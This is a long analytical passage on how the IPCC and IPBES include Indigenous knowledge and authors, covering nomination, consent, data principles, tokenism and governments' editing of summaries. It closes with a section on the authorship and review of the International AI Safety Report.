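Some governments may have stronger reasons to pass people over. A ministry fighting a People's land claim in court has little incentive to nominate the scholar who testified for the other side. Measuring how often this happens would be hard, because a nomination that was never made leaves no record.

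Active recruitment can help bring Indigenous authors into assessments. Before the call for AR7 authors, the IPCC and organisations such as the Inuit Circumpolar Council and the Assembly of First Nations, which represents First Nations in Canada, co-hosted meetings to encourage nominations. Harper described these meetings while speaking in Reading, according to Skea and colleagues. Harper also said that the selection had not necessarily considered which regions the Indigenous authors came from, but that this had "worked out fortuitously". Future selections may be less regionally balanced if they don't consider this.

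Organisations with observer status at the IPCC can nominate authors without going through a government. In February 2020, the Inuit Circumpolar Council became the first Indigenous Peoples' organisation to gain that status. Its representatives had also attended Panel sessions as members of Canada's delegation, where they could ask for changes in wording, but they were there at Canada's invitation.

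According to IIED, the council's review comments, letters and direct approaches to government delegations were key to getting the IPCC to separate Indigenous knowledge from local knowledge in AR6. This work takes staff time, which is often unfunded, and a smaller organisation would struggle to keep it up for a whole assessment cycle.

Participants in Reading discussed a separate nomination route for Indigenous Peoples. The final recommendations are less specific, asking the IPCC to expand its nomination procedures and to consider Indigenous Peoples and local knowledge holders as an additional criterion when it selects authors. Unlike a separate route, this criterion would help only people who have already been nominated.

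### A body whose Indigenous members choose themselves

The UN climate convention has one body that follows the Declaration's principle more closely. Governments agreed in Paris in 2015 to set up the Local Communities and Indigenous Peoples Platform, which began operating in 2019. Its Facilitative Working Group has seven members from states and seven from Indigenous Peoples, one for each of the UN's Indigenous regions. Indigenous Peoples choose their own members. The IPCC's briefing for the Reading workshop calls it the first UN mechanism to give Indigenous Peoples and states equal representation and allow self-selection.

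This was possible because Indigenous Peoples had already organised themselves. *Indigenous knowledge systems* describes how they settle priorities within each region and then agree on common positions in a caucus, the International Indigenous Peoples Forum on Climate Change. Dalee Sambo Dorough, one of the chapter's three authors, chaired the Inuit Circumpolar Council, so this is partly an insider's account. Still, the networks exist, and the IPCC could ask them for nominees without inventing a new procedure.

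Equal seats on the Working Group haven't given Indigenous Peoples equal power in the climate talks. The group runs a programme of work on knowledge and participation, while states negotiate the agreements. The Inuit Circumpolar Council's *Policy Paper on the Matter of "Local Communities"* (2020) objects that Indigenous Peoples have no right to speak during formal negotiations on texts and may not even be able to observe them. The IPCC's briefing similarly objects that UN participation schemes in general give participants no real negotiating power and are not binding.

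Seven people can't represent thousands of Peoples the way a delegate represents a government. A small forest People in the Congo Basin, for example, may have had little say in who fills Africa's seat. Choosing a representative also differs from choosing an author, because a representative needs the trust of the region's organisations, while someone writing a section on snow needs to know the research on it.

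An assessment could let Indigenous networks choose members of a body that oversees the work and nominate authors, from whom scientists would select by expertise. IPBES has partly done this. Most members of its task force are Indigenous, but IPBES appoints them itself.

The platform's name includes local communities, but they had no representatives on the Working Group when it started. The Inuit Circumpolar Council therefore helped negotiate an agreement that the group's work on knowledge would cover only Indigenous knowledge until local communities had representatives.

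### One term or two?

Naming Indigenous Peoples and local communities together goes back to the environmental agreements of 1992. The Rio Declaration refers to "indigenous people and their communities and other local communities", which makes Indigenous communities one kind of local community. The Convention on Biological Diversity used a similar pairing, and IPBES later used "indigenous and local knowledge".

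In July 2023, three UN bodies on Indigenous rights jointly asked states to drop the phrase "Indigenous Peoples and local communities" from environmental treaties. The three are the Permanent Forum on Indigenous Issues, a Special Rapporteur on Indigenous Peoples' rights, and a group of independent advisers known as the Expert Mechanism. Together they call themselves the UN mechanisms of Indigenous Peoples. They met in Rome in February 2024 and explained their reasons in their *Outcome Document* (2024).

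Critics of the phrase "Indigenous Peoples and local communities" argue mainly that grouping Indigenous Peoples with people who don't hold the same collective rights makes it easier to treat Indigenous Peoples as stakeholders rather than rights holders. They also object to the practical effects. If a fund reports that it gave ten million dollars to "Indigenous Peoples and local communities", nobody can tell whether any Indigenous organisation received any of it. Combined seats cause a similar problem, because Indigenous Peoples may have to choose their representatives jointly with others.

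The Inuit Circumpolar Council makes these points too and adds others. Inuit have land claims agreements and constitutional recognition, which local communities in the same territories don't have. Governments have never defined "local communities", which haven't organised themselves as a group in any intergovernmental body, so states tend to invoke their rights for them. The council also argues that states probably represent local communities already.

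That last argument is the weakest. It may hold for a farming town that shares the language and culture of the national majority, but a government can give as little attention to a poor fishing village as to an Indigenous one. The argument about definition is stronger, since it is hard to give a seat to a group when nobody has settled who belongs to it.

IPBES's practical reason for using the joint term is that it can then invite people whose governments don't recognise them as Indigenous. This matters especially in Africa. A participant in Reading said that many African governments decline to use the word "indigenous" because they regard everyone in the country as indigenous, and that "local" or "traditional" might suit the region better. Those governments might nominate few people in response to a call for Indigenous knowledge alone, even if many herders and forest peoples live in their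 countries.

However, African communities often use the word "Indigenous". A representative of the Chepkitale Indigenous People Development Project, from Mount Elgon in Kenya, took part in the Montreal workshop. In 2017 the African Court on Human and Peoples' Rights recognised another Kenyan community, the Ogiek of the Mau Forest, as an Indigenous population, although the government had disputed this. The UN bodies hold that Peoples have a right to identify themselves, wherever they live, so a government's refusal to use the word doesn't determine whether a People is Indigenous.

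Some groups fit neither term well. The Saamaka of Suriname, who also had a representative in Montreal, descend from Africans who escaped slavery in the seventeenth and eighteenth centuries. They are not indigenous to South America, but the Inter-American Court of Human Rights ruled in 2007 that, as a tribal people, they have collective rights to their territory. Calling them a local community would understate their rights, and a workshop open only to Indigenous Peoples might have left them out.

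The two sides are mostly concerned with different stages of the work. IPBES wants broad wording when it invites people, while the UN bodies and the Inuit Circumpolar Council object above all to the phrase in findings, budgets and legal texts. An assessment could invite people broadly, record how each participant's community describes itself, and then refer to the groups separately in its text, as the IPCC already does with the two kinds of knowledge. The political difficulty would remain, because a government that says it has no Indigenous Peoples may object to a sentence that names one.

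States have not settled the question in biodiversity policy either. In late 2025 a new body on Article 8(j) of the biodiversity convention held its first meeting, in Panama City. The Inuit Circumpolar Council (2025) accused states of failing to negotiate in good faith on the body's programme and working methods. Its chair, Sara Olsvig, said that the continued conflation of Indigenous Peoples with local communities "dilutes the rights of Indigenous ..." (Eye on the Arctic, *Inuit sound alarm after UN biodiversity talks*). The UN Permanent Forum on Indigenous Issues (2025) also welcomed work by the other two UN bodies on Indigenous Peoples' rights on the need for a clear distinction.

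### Consent at a workshop, step by step

Choosing the right representative does not settle what happens to the knowledge that person shares. In *Indigenous knowledge systems*, Van Bavel and colleagues read the right to "control" knowledge in Article 31 of the Declaration literally, as including the power to limit or prevent its use. People usually exercise that power through free, prior and informed consent, which means they agree without pressure, before the use begins, and knowing what it will be.

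Ballard and colleagues print the consent rules for the Montreal workshop in full. Organisers first describe IPBES and the assessment, and say how they plan to use and distribute what participants tell them. This discussion must continue until participants feel comfortable and well informed. The organisers return to it at the end of the workshop, when participants know what they have said.

The community participants, the assessment authors and the support staff all agreed to the rules, and the report lists their names. Participants who represent an organisation or community also become "guardians" of its knowledge. IPBES must discuss any use of that knowledge with them and get their approval. Guardians are expected to ask their communities for advice when they need it, and for consent when they think the matter requires it. The rules include a warning that sharing some details, such as where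 medicinal plants grow, can do harm.

Much depends on the guardian's judgement. A practical guide from BES-Net (2024), a UN-backed network that supports national ecosystem assessments, advises that one person's or institution's consent is not enough if others in the community are unaware of the project or wary of it. The IPBES Approach recognises that elders, women, young people and extended families may hold different rights in the same knowledge. A guardian could phone home during the two days in Montreal, but could hardly bring all these people together. Sending the questions to communities weeks in advance would make the consent more meaningful.

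During the discussion, participants can decline to answer any question or skip any activity. They can ask the organisers not to record something, or to record it only as a general statement about a region or country. After the workshop, the organisers send the draft report to all participants, who can correct it, add to it and approve it before publication. Participants keep the intellectual property rights in what they contribute.

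They can also withdraw information later, and IPBES will delete its records of it on request. But IPBES can't change a published assessment, so withdrawing information after publication won't remove it from the report. IPBES also tells participants that it can't control what others do with its public reports, which anyone can download, quote or use to train an AI system.

Participants approve the record of the workshop but not the assessment. They can comment on the assessment's drafts, but its authors alone are responsible for the final text. IPBES's data guideline for authors, *Considerations When Working with Indigenous and Local Knowledge* (2022), acknowledges that communities, like all other owners of knowledge and data, have no final consent over findings, because findings are meant to follow from a review of the evidence.

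This limit is justified because a community that could veto findings could block one that its hunters were taking too many animals, and readers would trust the rest of the report less. Consent can still cover what the community contributed. For example, a community can stop authors from using its account of where the last animals of a species live, even if it can't stop them from concluding that the species is declining.

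### FAIR, CARE and a medicinal plant

The same tension affects how assessments store data. The FAIR principles, which many scientific bodies follow, require data to be findable, accessible, interoperable and reusable. Other researchers should be able to find a dataset in a catalogue, retrieve it by a standard method, combine it with other data, and reuse it under a clear licence. The IPCC applies these principles to the data behind its figures.

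The CARE principles, which the Global Indigenous Data Alliance published in 2019, stand for collective benefit, authority to control, responsibility and ethics. The people the data come from should benefit from their use and decide who may use them. Researchers must explain how their use of the data supports those people. The people's rights and well-being come first for as long as the data exist. CARE is one way to put into practice Indigenous data sovereignty, the right of Indigenous Peoples to govern data about them or from them. IPBES requires its experts to follow the CARE principles.

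The San of southern Africa chewed hoodia, a succulent plant, to hold off hunger and thirst on long hunts, and botanists described the practice in print. In the 1990s a South African government research council patented the plant's appetite-suppressing compounds and licensed them to a British company without consulting the San. The San secured a share of the royalties in 2003, after the patent had become a public controversy.

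Neither FAIR nor CARE existed at the time, but the botanists' account had several qualities that FAIR now promotes. Other researchers could find it, read it, connect it with chemistry and reuse it. By the standards of CARE, almost everything had gone wrong, because the San had no say in the patent and at first no share in the proceeds.

Suppose a community sends IPBES an unpublished report on a similar plant, including its species, how to prepare it and where it grows. Under open-data practice, an author would put the report in a public repository. Under CARE, the author would first ask the community, which might refuse. The IPBES guideline allows a compromise. With the community's formal consent, IPBES can keep the report in a closed repository and publish only the metadata, which describe the document and explain how to request access. In the chapter, authors can summarise how people use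 medicinal plants without giving the details.

This is compatible with a strict reading of FAIR, which allows conditions on access. The main drawback is that outsiders can't check the chapter against its source. Under the IPCC's rule on grey literature, a report closed to reviewers could not serve as evidence. IPBES can ask its task force or workshop participants to look at sensitive material, and a community may well trust them more than an anonymous reviewer. Other readers must then rely on the judgement of the task force or participants.

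IPBES concedes that an author who finds a publication like the botanists' usually can't find out whether the community consented. It therefore asks authors to look for warning signs: details of medicines, details of rituals or spiritual practices, and criticism of Indigenous Peoples or local communities. They can send such material to the support unit for checking. If a detailed case study relies on only one or a few papers, they could also contact the community. Authors record their concerns, and any material they rejected, in a data management report.

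The first two signs are sensible, but the third needs care. A critical study may be unfair, or may rest on fieldwork that nobody consented to, but it may also be right. If authors dropped studies because they were unflattering, the assessment would become less reliable, and readers would have good reason to doubt its favourable findings too. The list of rejected material is a useful safeguard because it lets outsiders see what authors left out.

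The guideline also acknowledges that FAIR often fails the communities themselves. Most IPBES products are available only online and only in English, apart from the summaries for policymakers and a few others. A drug company can therefore find and use a chapter on medicinal plants more easily than many of the people whose knowledge is in it. Publishing more translations would help without restricting anyone's access.

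Participants in Montreal had a broader worry that monitoring programmes could take their communities' data to places where others make the decisions, and so increase outside control over their lands. This could happen even if a community shared its data willingly, so participants wanted communities to run their own monitoring and to receive outside help only when they ask for it.

### Who approves the final wording?

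Contributing authors at IPBES accept fairly hard terms. Under the guideline, the assessment's authors should warn them at the outset that the final text may omit, shorten or heavily edit their contribution, and that IPBES may publish their full submission in a data report. Contributors must confirm that they have authority to share any Indigenous or local knowledge they include and that none of it is confidential. In return, the assessment's authors should "where possible" send them the relevant passages to review and approve. Workshop participants have a similar safeguard when a chapter quotes part of a workshop report in full or presents one of its case studies.

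The Reading proposal would go further by letting Indigenous contributing authors approve edits to their own text. Skea and colleagues record that participants wanted this "in line with" free, prior and informed consent. Some authors interviewed for the IIED briefing wanted contributors to have complete autonomy over their texts.

The reference to consent suggests a way to reconcile the proposal with the lead authors' responsibility for the chapter. Consent lets people refuse a use of their knowledge, but it doesn't oblige anyone to publish their words. If a contributor and a lead author couldn't agree on an edit, the contributor could withdraw the passage, and the lead author could note the gap in the chapter. IPBES already lets workshop participants withdraw their information until publication. The IPCC would need an earlier deadline, before governments negotiate the summary.

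Participants in Reading also asked for a "strong protective mechanism" to recognise data sovereignty, consent and the UN Declaration. One discussion group wanted the IPCC's task group on data to adopt policies that cover consent and CARE alongside FAIR. The task group would be a practical place to start, since it already writes the IPCC's data guidelines. The recommendation for a protective mechanism doesn't specify who would run it or what would happen to an author who used a community's knowledge without permission.

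## Was the inclusion real or token?

Inclusion is token when others can see it but it gives the people included little influence on the result. Sherry Arnstein, who had advised the US government on citizen participation, described the idea in 1969 with a ladder of eight rungs, which ranked ways of involving people by how much power they gained. Arnstein called three of the rungs tokenism: informing people, consulting them, and letting them advise while officials keep the right to decide. By that standard nearly all participation in the IPCC and IPBES is token, because governments have the last word on the summaries and the selected authors on almost everything else. That may be a fair verdict on the institutions, but it can't distinguish a chapter that took Indigenous knowledge seriously from one that added a sentence about it. Five narrower questions can:

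1. Did people join before others had settled the outline, or only when there was a draft to comment on?
2. Could they decide what the text said, or only give advice?
3. Did anyone pay them, or at least cover their costs?
4. Did their material spread through the report and into its main findings, or did it stay in a box?
5. Did any conclusion come out differently because of what they contributed?

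A report can do well on one measure of inclusion and badly on another. For example, its authors might change a conclusion because of a hunter's published account without contacting the hunter.

### Timing, authority and pay

Most Indigenous participants in AR6 and the IPBES Global Assessment joined after others had made the main decisions. Governments agreed the outlines of the AR6 Working Group reports in September 2017, more than two years before the Inuit Circumpolar Council became an observer in its own name. The scoping documents did explicitly mention Indigenous Peoples, which IIED says helped shape the choice of authors and the framing of chapters. IPBES adopted its ILK procedures a year after governments set the scope of the Global Assessment.

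Someone who joins at the second draft can correct a paragraph or add an example, but can hardly ask for a different chapter. The nine IPCC and IPBES authors interviewed for the IIED briefing had seen this happen. The briefing concludes that late involvement often makes Indigenous contributing authors' participation tokenistic, and that when Indigenous Peoples take part in scoping, the outline is more likely to include Indigenous knowledge throughout the report. Nine interviews with authors who favour including Indigenous knowledge can show how late involvement leads to tokenism, but not how common this is.

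AR6 gave Indigenous contributing authors the most authority in its North America chapter. They had access to the entire chapter, not just their own section, so they could comment on how the other authors had written about their Peoples. The lead authors still had the final say, as they did in the Global Assessment.

IPBES authors must answer review comments, including those from dialogue workshops. In 2025 an external panel of twelve examined IPBES, using a survey with 195 responses and interviews and focus groups with more than 110 people. *Midterm review under the rolling work programme up to 2030* (Stott, Tshidada and colleagues, 2025) found that reviewers often don't know what became of their comments because IPBES publishes the responses in a form that is very hard to use. Among authors and fellows (early-career researchers attached to author teams), 56 per cent rated the review process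 as effective, compared with 73 per cent of all respondents.

Indigenous Peoples have even less authority higher up in IPBES. The Multidisciplinary Expert Panel, which oversees the selection of authors, had 25 members in 2025, of whom 24 had a background in natural science and two had expertise in ILK. No representative of Indigenous Peoples or local communities had ever sat on it. One reason appears in IPBES's *Report on the review of the Platform* (2019), written by an earlier external panel. It quotes a respondent who said that, when seats for such representatives were debated, some people feared the seats "would undermine the scientific credibility" of the Expert Panel.

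At the Plenary, observers can comment on agenda items, but their proposals count only if a member government takes them up and the others agree. Krug, Sterling and colleagues (2020), in *Stakeholder participation in IPBES*, surveyed views of this arrangement in May 2019, just after governments had approved the Global Assessment. Observers gave the Plenary 31.9 out of 55 for governance quality, their lowest score for any part of IPBES, while respondents from member states gave it 42.6. One respondent from an Indigenous organisation called participation "not effective". Another complained that observers have too little time to speak because they lack the rights governments have. The survey had only 29 complete responses, so the scores are a rough guide at best.

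Neither body paid its authors, Indigenous or otherwise. Both had some money for travel but allocated it by country. The IPCC's trust fund supports experts from developing countries and economies in transition, so the Canadian and US members of the North America team were not eligible. IPBES funds everyone from an eligible country who attends an ILK dialogue workshop, but Stott and colleagues list its rules on funding people from developed countries as one of the remaining barriers. A Sámi herder in Norway or an Inuit hunter in Canada may have far less money than the average citizen of their country.

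### Beyond the box

Both reports did better at spreading the material across chapters. Working Group II put Indigenous knowledge into every chapter, and the Global Assessment's Indigenous and local knowledge liaison group wrote questions for individual chapters. IIED recommends including both a dedicated section and material throughout, as in the North America chapter.

A place in a chapter doesn't guarantee influence. Duprat's *Who gets to define climate knowledge?* describes case studies in AR6 that came from knowledge holders' oral contributions. One is about a river in Finland, where Sámi knowledge and science together guided efforts to manage and protect it. This is better than a passing mention, because it covers what Sámi people did as well as what they observed. But a case study mostly illustrates a point the chapter already makes, and removing it wouldn't change the chapter's findings.

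*Knowing And Unknowing Transformative Change* (2026) criticises the 2024 IPBES transformative change assessment for marginalising Indigenous, critical and relational paradigms. The criticism suggests that an assessment can follow the full IPBES procedure, as this one did, and still rely mainly on one tradition of thought. However, a critic who wants a different theory of change will find almost any consensus report too narrow.

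### Did it change what the reports concluded?

One way to test whether Indigenous knowledge shaped a finding is to ask whether the finding would stand without it. The Global Assessment's best-known statement on Indigenous Peoples is that nature is declining on their lands too, but generally less rapidly than elsewhere. This would stand without Indigenous knowledge because it rests mainly on maps of Indigenous lands, such as those by Garnett and colleagues, combined with satellite and field data on forests and wildlife. In a 2013 study of this kind, Christoph Nolte, Arun Agrawal and others compared Indigenous territories in the Brazilian Amazon with similar unprotected land and found that the territories were especially good at preventing deforestation where pressure to clear land was high.

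This finding therefore came from ordinary science about Indigenous lands, and it is weaker evidence for Indigenous knowledge than people often assume. Satellite images can show that people cleared less forest, but not why. They may have managed it skilfully, had legal rights that kept loggers out, or been few in number. Researchers can allow for remoteness by comparing places equally far from a road. Separating the effects of knowledge from those of secure rights is much harder, because the same communities tend to have both.

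Inclusion may still have influenced which question the authors asked. IPBES had told them to consider what Indigenous Peoples contribute to caring for nature. A team without that instruction might have reported global trends and never looked at Indigenous lands separately.

The same summary contains a finding that did depend on what communities know. It draws on studies that recorded the indicators people use to judge the state of their own surroundings, and reports that 72 per cent of these indicators showed deterioration, based on the communities' observations. The result agreed with the scientific indicators, so it strengthened the assessment's main conclusion without changing it. It also depends on which communities researchers happened to visit, and a simple count gives a dried-up spring the same weight as a butterfly that has become rarer.

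Campaigners welcomed the summary of the IPCC's 2019 land report for recognising land rights, but its wording is cautious. It states, with medium confidence, that insecure tenure affects people's ability to adapt and to cut emissions from land. It also says that limited recognition of customary access and ownership can make people more vulnerable, and it lists recognising customary tenure among the policies that can help. Governments could accept these claims about the effects of secure tenure without agreeing that anyone has a right to land. The summary also calls for wider involvement in decisions, but it counts Indigenous Peoples among "local stakeholders", a status that many of their organisations reject.

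The evidence on tenure came mostly from economists, geographers and other researchers who had studied what happens when communities gain or lose control of land. The summary comes closer to crediting Indigenous and local knowledge itself when it states, with high confidence, that farming practices that include this knowledge can help with climate change, food security and land degradation together. The IPCC still relied on published research about these practices, but communities had developed them, so without their knowledge there would have been no such practices to study.

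A better candidate for a changed conclusion is AR6's explanation of why some people are more vulnerable to climate change than others. The Working Group II summary lists among the causes "historical and ongoing patterns of inequity such as colonialism". AR5 had barely mentioned colonial history. Indigenous scholars had made the argument for years, and some of them wrote parts of AR6, so their inclusion probably helped. But other social scientists had argued the same, and there was more literature to cite than in 2014, so nobody can say how much of the change would have happened without Indigenous authors.

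### "Ecosystem services" or "nature's contributions to people"?

IPBES also changed one of the main concepts of its field, partly in the name of Indigenous and local knowledge. Since the Millennium Ecosystem Assessment of 2005, scientists had used "ecosystem services" for the benefits people get from nature, such as clean water, timber and pollination. In January 2018, Sandra Díaz and colleagues, many of them leading IPBES authors, argued in *Science* for replacing the term with "nature's contributions to people". They thought that ecology and economics had dominated research on ecosystem services, and that treating nature as a stock yielding a flow of services had left too little room for the humanities and other world views.

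The new approach has 18 categories of contribution in three overlapping groups: regulating, material and non-material. Contributions can be harmful, as when animals spread disease. Authors can use the categories to compare places, which Díaz and colleagues call the generalising perspective. Or they can take a context-specific perspective and describe the relationship in a community's own terms, without dividing it into categories. A salmon run, for example, would be food and a source of identity in the generalising perspective, but a context-specific description could present it as a visit from relatives to whom people owe respect.

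Specialists in ecosystem services objected strongly. Leon Braat, who edited the journal *Ecosystem Services*, published five reasons why the journal would have rejected the paper. Rudolf de Groot and others replied that ecosystem services already were nature's contributions to people. They and other critics thought their field had long included culture, and some worried that a new term would confuse governments that had only recently learned the old one. *Disentangling 'ecosystem services' and 'nature's contributions to people'* (Kadykalo and colleagues, 2019) partly supported each side. It found that research on ecosystem services had already dealt with culture, harmful effects of nature, and Indigenous and local knowledge, but that the context-specific perspective was newer.

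*The 2019 review of IPBES and future priorities* (Stevance, Bridgewater and colleagues, 2019), written by that year's external reviewers and their coordinators, left open whether such a large conceptual change should originate in an assessment at all, rather than in scientific debate. If an assessment is supposed to report the state of knowledge, its authors are in an awkward position when they introduce a concept and then organise the evidence by it. But a body that could use only established concepts would always have to describe Indigenous knowledge in terms that scientists had chosen earlier.

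The change had a real effect, since IPBES authors now have a recognised way to report a relationship with nature without converting it into services. But it was a smaller break than either side implied. Most people who argued about it were scientists, and "contributions to people" still describes nature by what it gives, which fits badly with a world view built on mutual duties. The old term, "ecosystem services", survives in IPBES's own name and remains standard in the UN's system of ecosystem accounts, which national statistical offices use.

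### What governments take out

Indigenous knowledge that appears in the chapters can still be cut when delegations negotiate the Summary for Policymakers. They review each sentence on a screen, and any delegation can object. If a dispute continues, a smaller group of delegates and authors looks for wording that everyone can accept. The authors can refuse wording that the chapters don't support, but they can't insist on keeping a sentence just because the chapters support it. When time runs short, deleting the disputed sentence is often the easiest way to reach agreement.

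One of the best-documented cases is from Berlin in April 2014, where governments were approving the AR5 summary on cutting emissions. Robert Stavins, a Harvard economist, had jointly led the chapter on international cooperation. In a letter to the working group's leaders, which he then published, he reported that delegates would agree to the summary's section on that subject only after removing everything any government found uncomfortable. They cut nearly three quarters of the text, including most of the explanations and examples. Many delegates also represented their countries in the UN climate talks, and Stavins thought this was a conflict of interest because the summary's wording might affect their negotiating positions. The material stayed in the full chapter, though few ministers read the chapters.

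What happened to the Berlin passage, which didn't concern Indigenous Peoples, could easily happen to one that did, because governments are parties to disputes over Indigenous land just as they are to climate treaties. IIED expects AR7 authors to meet resistance to language on colonialism, land rights and Indigenous sovereignty. The argument over free, prior and informed consent at the IPBES session in Manchester shows that such objections can come up in negotiations. Stott and colleagues were also told that approval of IPBES summaries was becoming more adversarial, with delegations challenging some of the findings authors presented.

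A 2026 review of global environmental assessments, summarised in Stockholm Resilience Centre's *Beyond consensus*, concludes that line-by-line approval often produces lowest-common-denominator text. That is a fair description of Berlin, but the reference to colonialism survived approval in 2022. Governments can also add what scientists would have left out, as Maud Borie and Mike Hulme showed in a 2015 study of how IPBES agreed its conceptual framework. Bolivia's delegation had pressed for the framework to include Mother Earth.

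Authors, like governments, remove material from assessments. They must reduce a chapter of several hundred pages to a few key messages, and they tend to prefer statements that hold everywhere. Stockholm Resilience Centre's *How Indigenous Peoples and local communities can have a greater say* (2026) reports that diverse knowledge is often lost or hidden at this stage. Knowledge holders may have no part in it. SwedBio's *Synthesise while acknowledging diverging evidence* reports that they contributed to the pollination assessment but did not help produce its summary. IPBES has since added a workshop at which participants discuss the draft summary.

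The difficulty may lie in consensus itself. *Participation and inclusiveness in the Intergovernmental Science–Policy Platform* (Díaz-Reviriego, Turnhout and Beck, 2019) reviewed research on how IPBES works and identified a paradox. IPBES seeks diverse participants and then asks them to agree, both when authors write and when governments decide, so the more the participants differ, the more they must leave out.

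*Unpacking the task of synthesis when weaving knowledge systems for biodiversity assessments* (Tengö, Díaz-Reviriego and colleagues, 2026), the study behind the Stockholm summary, proposes a partial remedy. Eight Indigenous and non-Indigenous researchers reviewed the literature and reflected on three IPBES assessments in which team members had taken part. They suggest that assessment authors could issue both majority and minority messages, much as a court publishes dissenting opinions. The IPCC's principles already allow its reports to represent differing scientific views. But a government that wants a sentence deleted might still refuse to let it appear as a dissent.

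### Critics, insiders and precedents

Most of the published criticism comes from people who took part. In *Making room for meaningful inclusion of Indigenous and local knowledge* (2025), Huambachano, Nemogá Soto and Mwampamba, three Indigenous scholars and ILK experts from the Global South, draw on their work in the "ILK Team" for the third chapter of the IPBES values assessment, which governments approved in 2022. They value the experience, see room for improvement, and recommend that future assessments actively involve Indigenous Peoples and local communities. Three people's account of one chapter can't establish how IPBES treats its authors in general, but they know things that an outside survey would have missed.

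The critics also overlap with each other and with the insiders. The ILK task force surveyed participants for a review of its own work, and IPBES (2023) thanked Huambachano, Mwampamba and Álvaro Fernández-Llamazares for responding. Fernández-Llamazares also co-wrote the Tengö study and a published defence of IPBES. Victoria Reyes-García, the lead author of that defence, is among those IIED thanks for sharing their expertise. These ties don't make their conclusions wrong, but counting the studies as separate confirmations would repeat the error of the 1978 whale count, in which two methods agreed partly because they shared a weakness. Some support comes from outside this group. *Indigenous Participation and the Incorporation of Indigenous Knowledge and Perspectives*, a systematic review of research on global environmental governance, identified 31 papers that discuss hierarchies of knowledge,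 often with Western science ranked above Indigenous knowledge.

The two external reviews of IPBES are more independent and more favourable than most of the critics. The 2019 panel had ten members and drew on surveys, interviews and focus groups. It credited IPBES with "important advances" in working with Indigenous Peoples and local communities, but also reported "significant frustrations" over its failure to set up the participatory mechanism that governments had agreed. The panel also thought that local knowledge had largely been left behind. Six years later, Stott and colleagues called the inclusion of ILK "a major success". In their survey, 89 per cent agreed that IPBES recognises and respects such knowledge, and 78 per cent agreed that it treats knowledge systems and regions in a balanced way. The survey mostly reached people who already dealt with IPBES.

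In 2021 Yolanda Lopez-Maldonado, a Maya scientist, published a comment on a paper that had grown out of work for IPBES and dealt with Indigenous rights in biodiversity policy. In its title, she urged scientists to "practice what you preach" and respect Indigenous rights and agency in science too. Fourteen researchers, including a co-chair of the Global Assessment, replied in *Response to "Practice what you preach"* (Reyes-García, Fernández-Llamazares et al., 2021). They defended IPBES as one of the most inclusive processes of its kind and pointed out that some communities choose to work with outside scientists. They also acknowledged that they were non-Indigenous and privileged, and that their efforts could not undo historical injustices.

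Much of this disagreement comes from judging IPBES by different standards. IPBES does well compared with other global assessments, as both the external reviews and Reyes-García and colleagues found. But the make-up of its Expert Panel shows that it still falls well short of the principle that Indigenous Peoples should take part in decisions that affect them.

The insiders argue that even a modest inclusion makes the next one easier. IIED gives the example of a figure in the IPCC's 2019 report on the ocean and frozen regions, which presents Indigenous and local knowledge as valid on their own terms and also able to produce new knowledge together with science. The IPCC has no formal rule to this effect, but when a colleague later objected that Indigenous knowledge needed scientific confirmation, authors could point to the published figure. Such precedents helped settle internal disputes and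 supported sections that Indigenous authors led and based mainly on Indigenous evidence.

The IPCC's record since AR5 is consistent with this, because each cycle has gone further than the one before. Working Group I, which covers physical science, had been the most reluctant. Duprat, who studied its planning documents as an intern there with two staff members, reports that their references to Indigenous knowledge have more than tripled. But over the same years, Indigenous organisations became observers and lobbied governments, and researchers published more on the subject. The interviewees had used precedents to win arguments, so they are well placed to say that the precedents worked in those cases, but not how AR7 would have turned out without them.

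A precedent can also set a low standard. AR6 set a precedent for giving a chapter an Indigenous writing team, but the team worked unpaid and without control of the final text, and later assessments could repeat those terms. A precedent is also useful only if people taking part in the assessment can cite it. Of the 1,019 people who applied to be authors for Working Group I in AR7, 27 identified themselves as having an Indigenous background or Indigenous knowledge.

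## Whose knowledge do the international AI reports draw on now?

The IPCC at least asks applicants whether they are Indigenous. The two international reports closest to an assessment of AI safety list their contributors only by institution or country, and neither identifies anyone as Indigenous. One is the International AI Safety Report, which governments commissioned at a summit in 2023. The other comes from a scientific panel that the UN General Assembly created in 2025. Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist who helped develop the methods behind today's AI systems, chairs the International AI Safety Report and co-chairs the UN panel.

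### Who writes the International AI Safety Report

The governments that met at Bletchley Park in England in November 2023 wanted a shared scientific account of what advanced AI can do and how it might cause harm. Bengio's team published an interim version of that account in May 2024, a first full edition in January 2025 and a second in February 2026. The team also issues shorter "key updates" between editions, the first in October 2025.

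The latest edition, *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), reviews the abilities of general-purpose AI (systems that can handle many kinds of task). It sorts the risks into malicious use, such as fraud and cyberattacks; malfunctions, including loss of human control; and systemic risks, such as effects on jobs. It also reviews ways to manage these risks but, like IPCC reports, doesn't recommend policies.

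Governments have much less power over this report than over the IPCC's. The writers have full discretion over the content, and Bengio has ultimate responsibility for it. Twenty-nine countries, the EU, the UN and the OECD (whose members are mostly wealthy states) nominated an Expert Advisory Panel, but it gives only technical feedback. No delegation approves the text line by line, so a government can't strike out a sentence about Indigenous data or press for one in negotiations, the way Bolivia pressed for Mother Earth at IPBES.

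Several of the nominating countries, including Australia, Brazil, Canada, Mexico, New Zealand and the Philippines, are home to many Indigenous Peoples. The three African nominating countries are Kenya, Nigeria and Rwanda. Australia chose Liming Zhu, a research director at the national science agency, according to the Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *International AI safety report 2026* (2025). A computing expert is a natural choice for a panel that gives technical feedback, and other governments presumably reasoned the same way.

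The writing team has just over 30 members, almost all of whom work at universities, institutes or think tanks in Europe or North America. The clearest exception is Kwan Yee Ng of Concordia AI, a Beijing organisation. Nobody on the team gives an affiliation in Africa, Latin America or South Asia. The team therefore draws on a small number of research communities, and many people in them already know each other's work. Affiliations don't show where someone grew up or which People they belong to, so readers can't tell from them whether any of the writers is Indigenous.

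A wider group reviews the drafts. Specialists read the early versions, then the advisory panel, 24 senior advisers, and representatives of industry and civil society read a consolidated draft. The 30 or so civil society reviewers include the African Centre for Technology Studies and AI Forum New Zealand, an association that also has a Māori name. They also include Old Ways New, an Australian consultancy that Angie Abdilla, a palawa (Aboriginal Tasmanian) woman, founded to bring Indigenous knowledge into technology design. The companies include Digital Umuganda, which builds Kinyarwanda language data in Rwanda.

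Old Ways New is the closest thing to an Indigenous reviewer on the list, but outsiders can't judge its influence. The writers consider reviewers' feedback and use it "where appropriate". The IPCC answers each comment and releases its replies, but the writers' published account of their own process doesn't commit them to doing either.

### What counts as evidence

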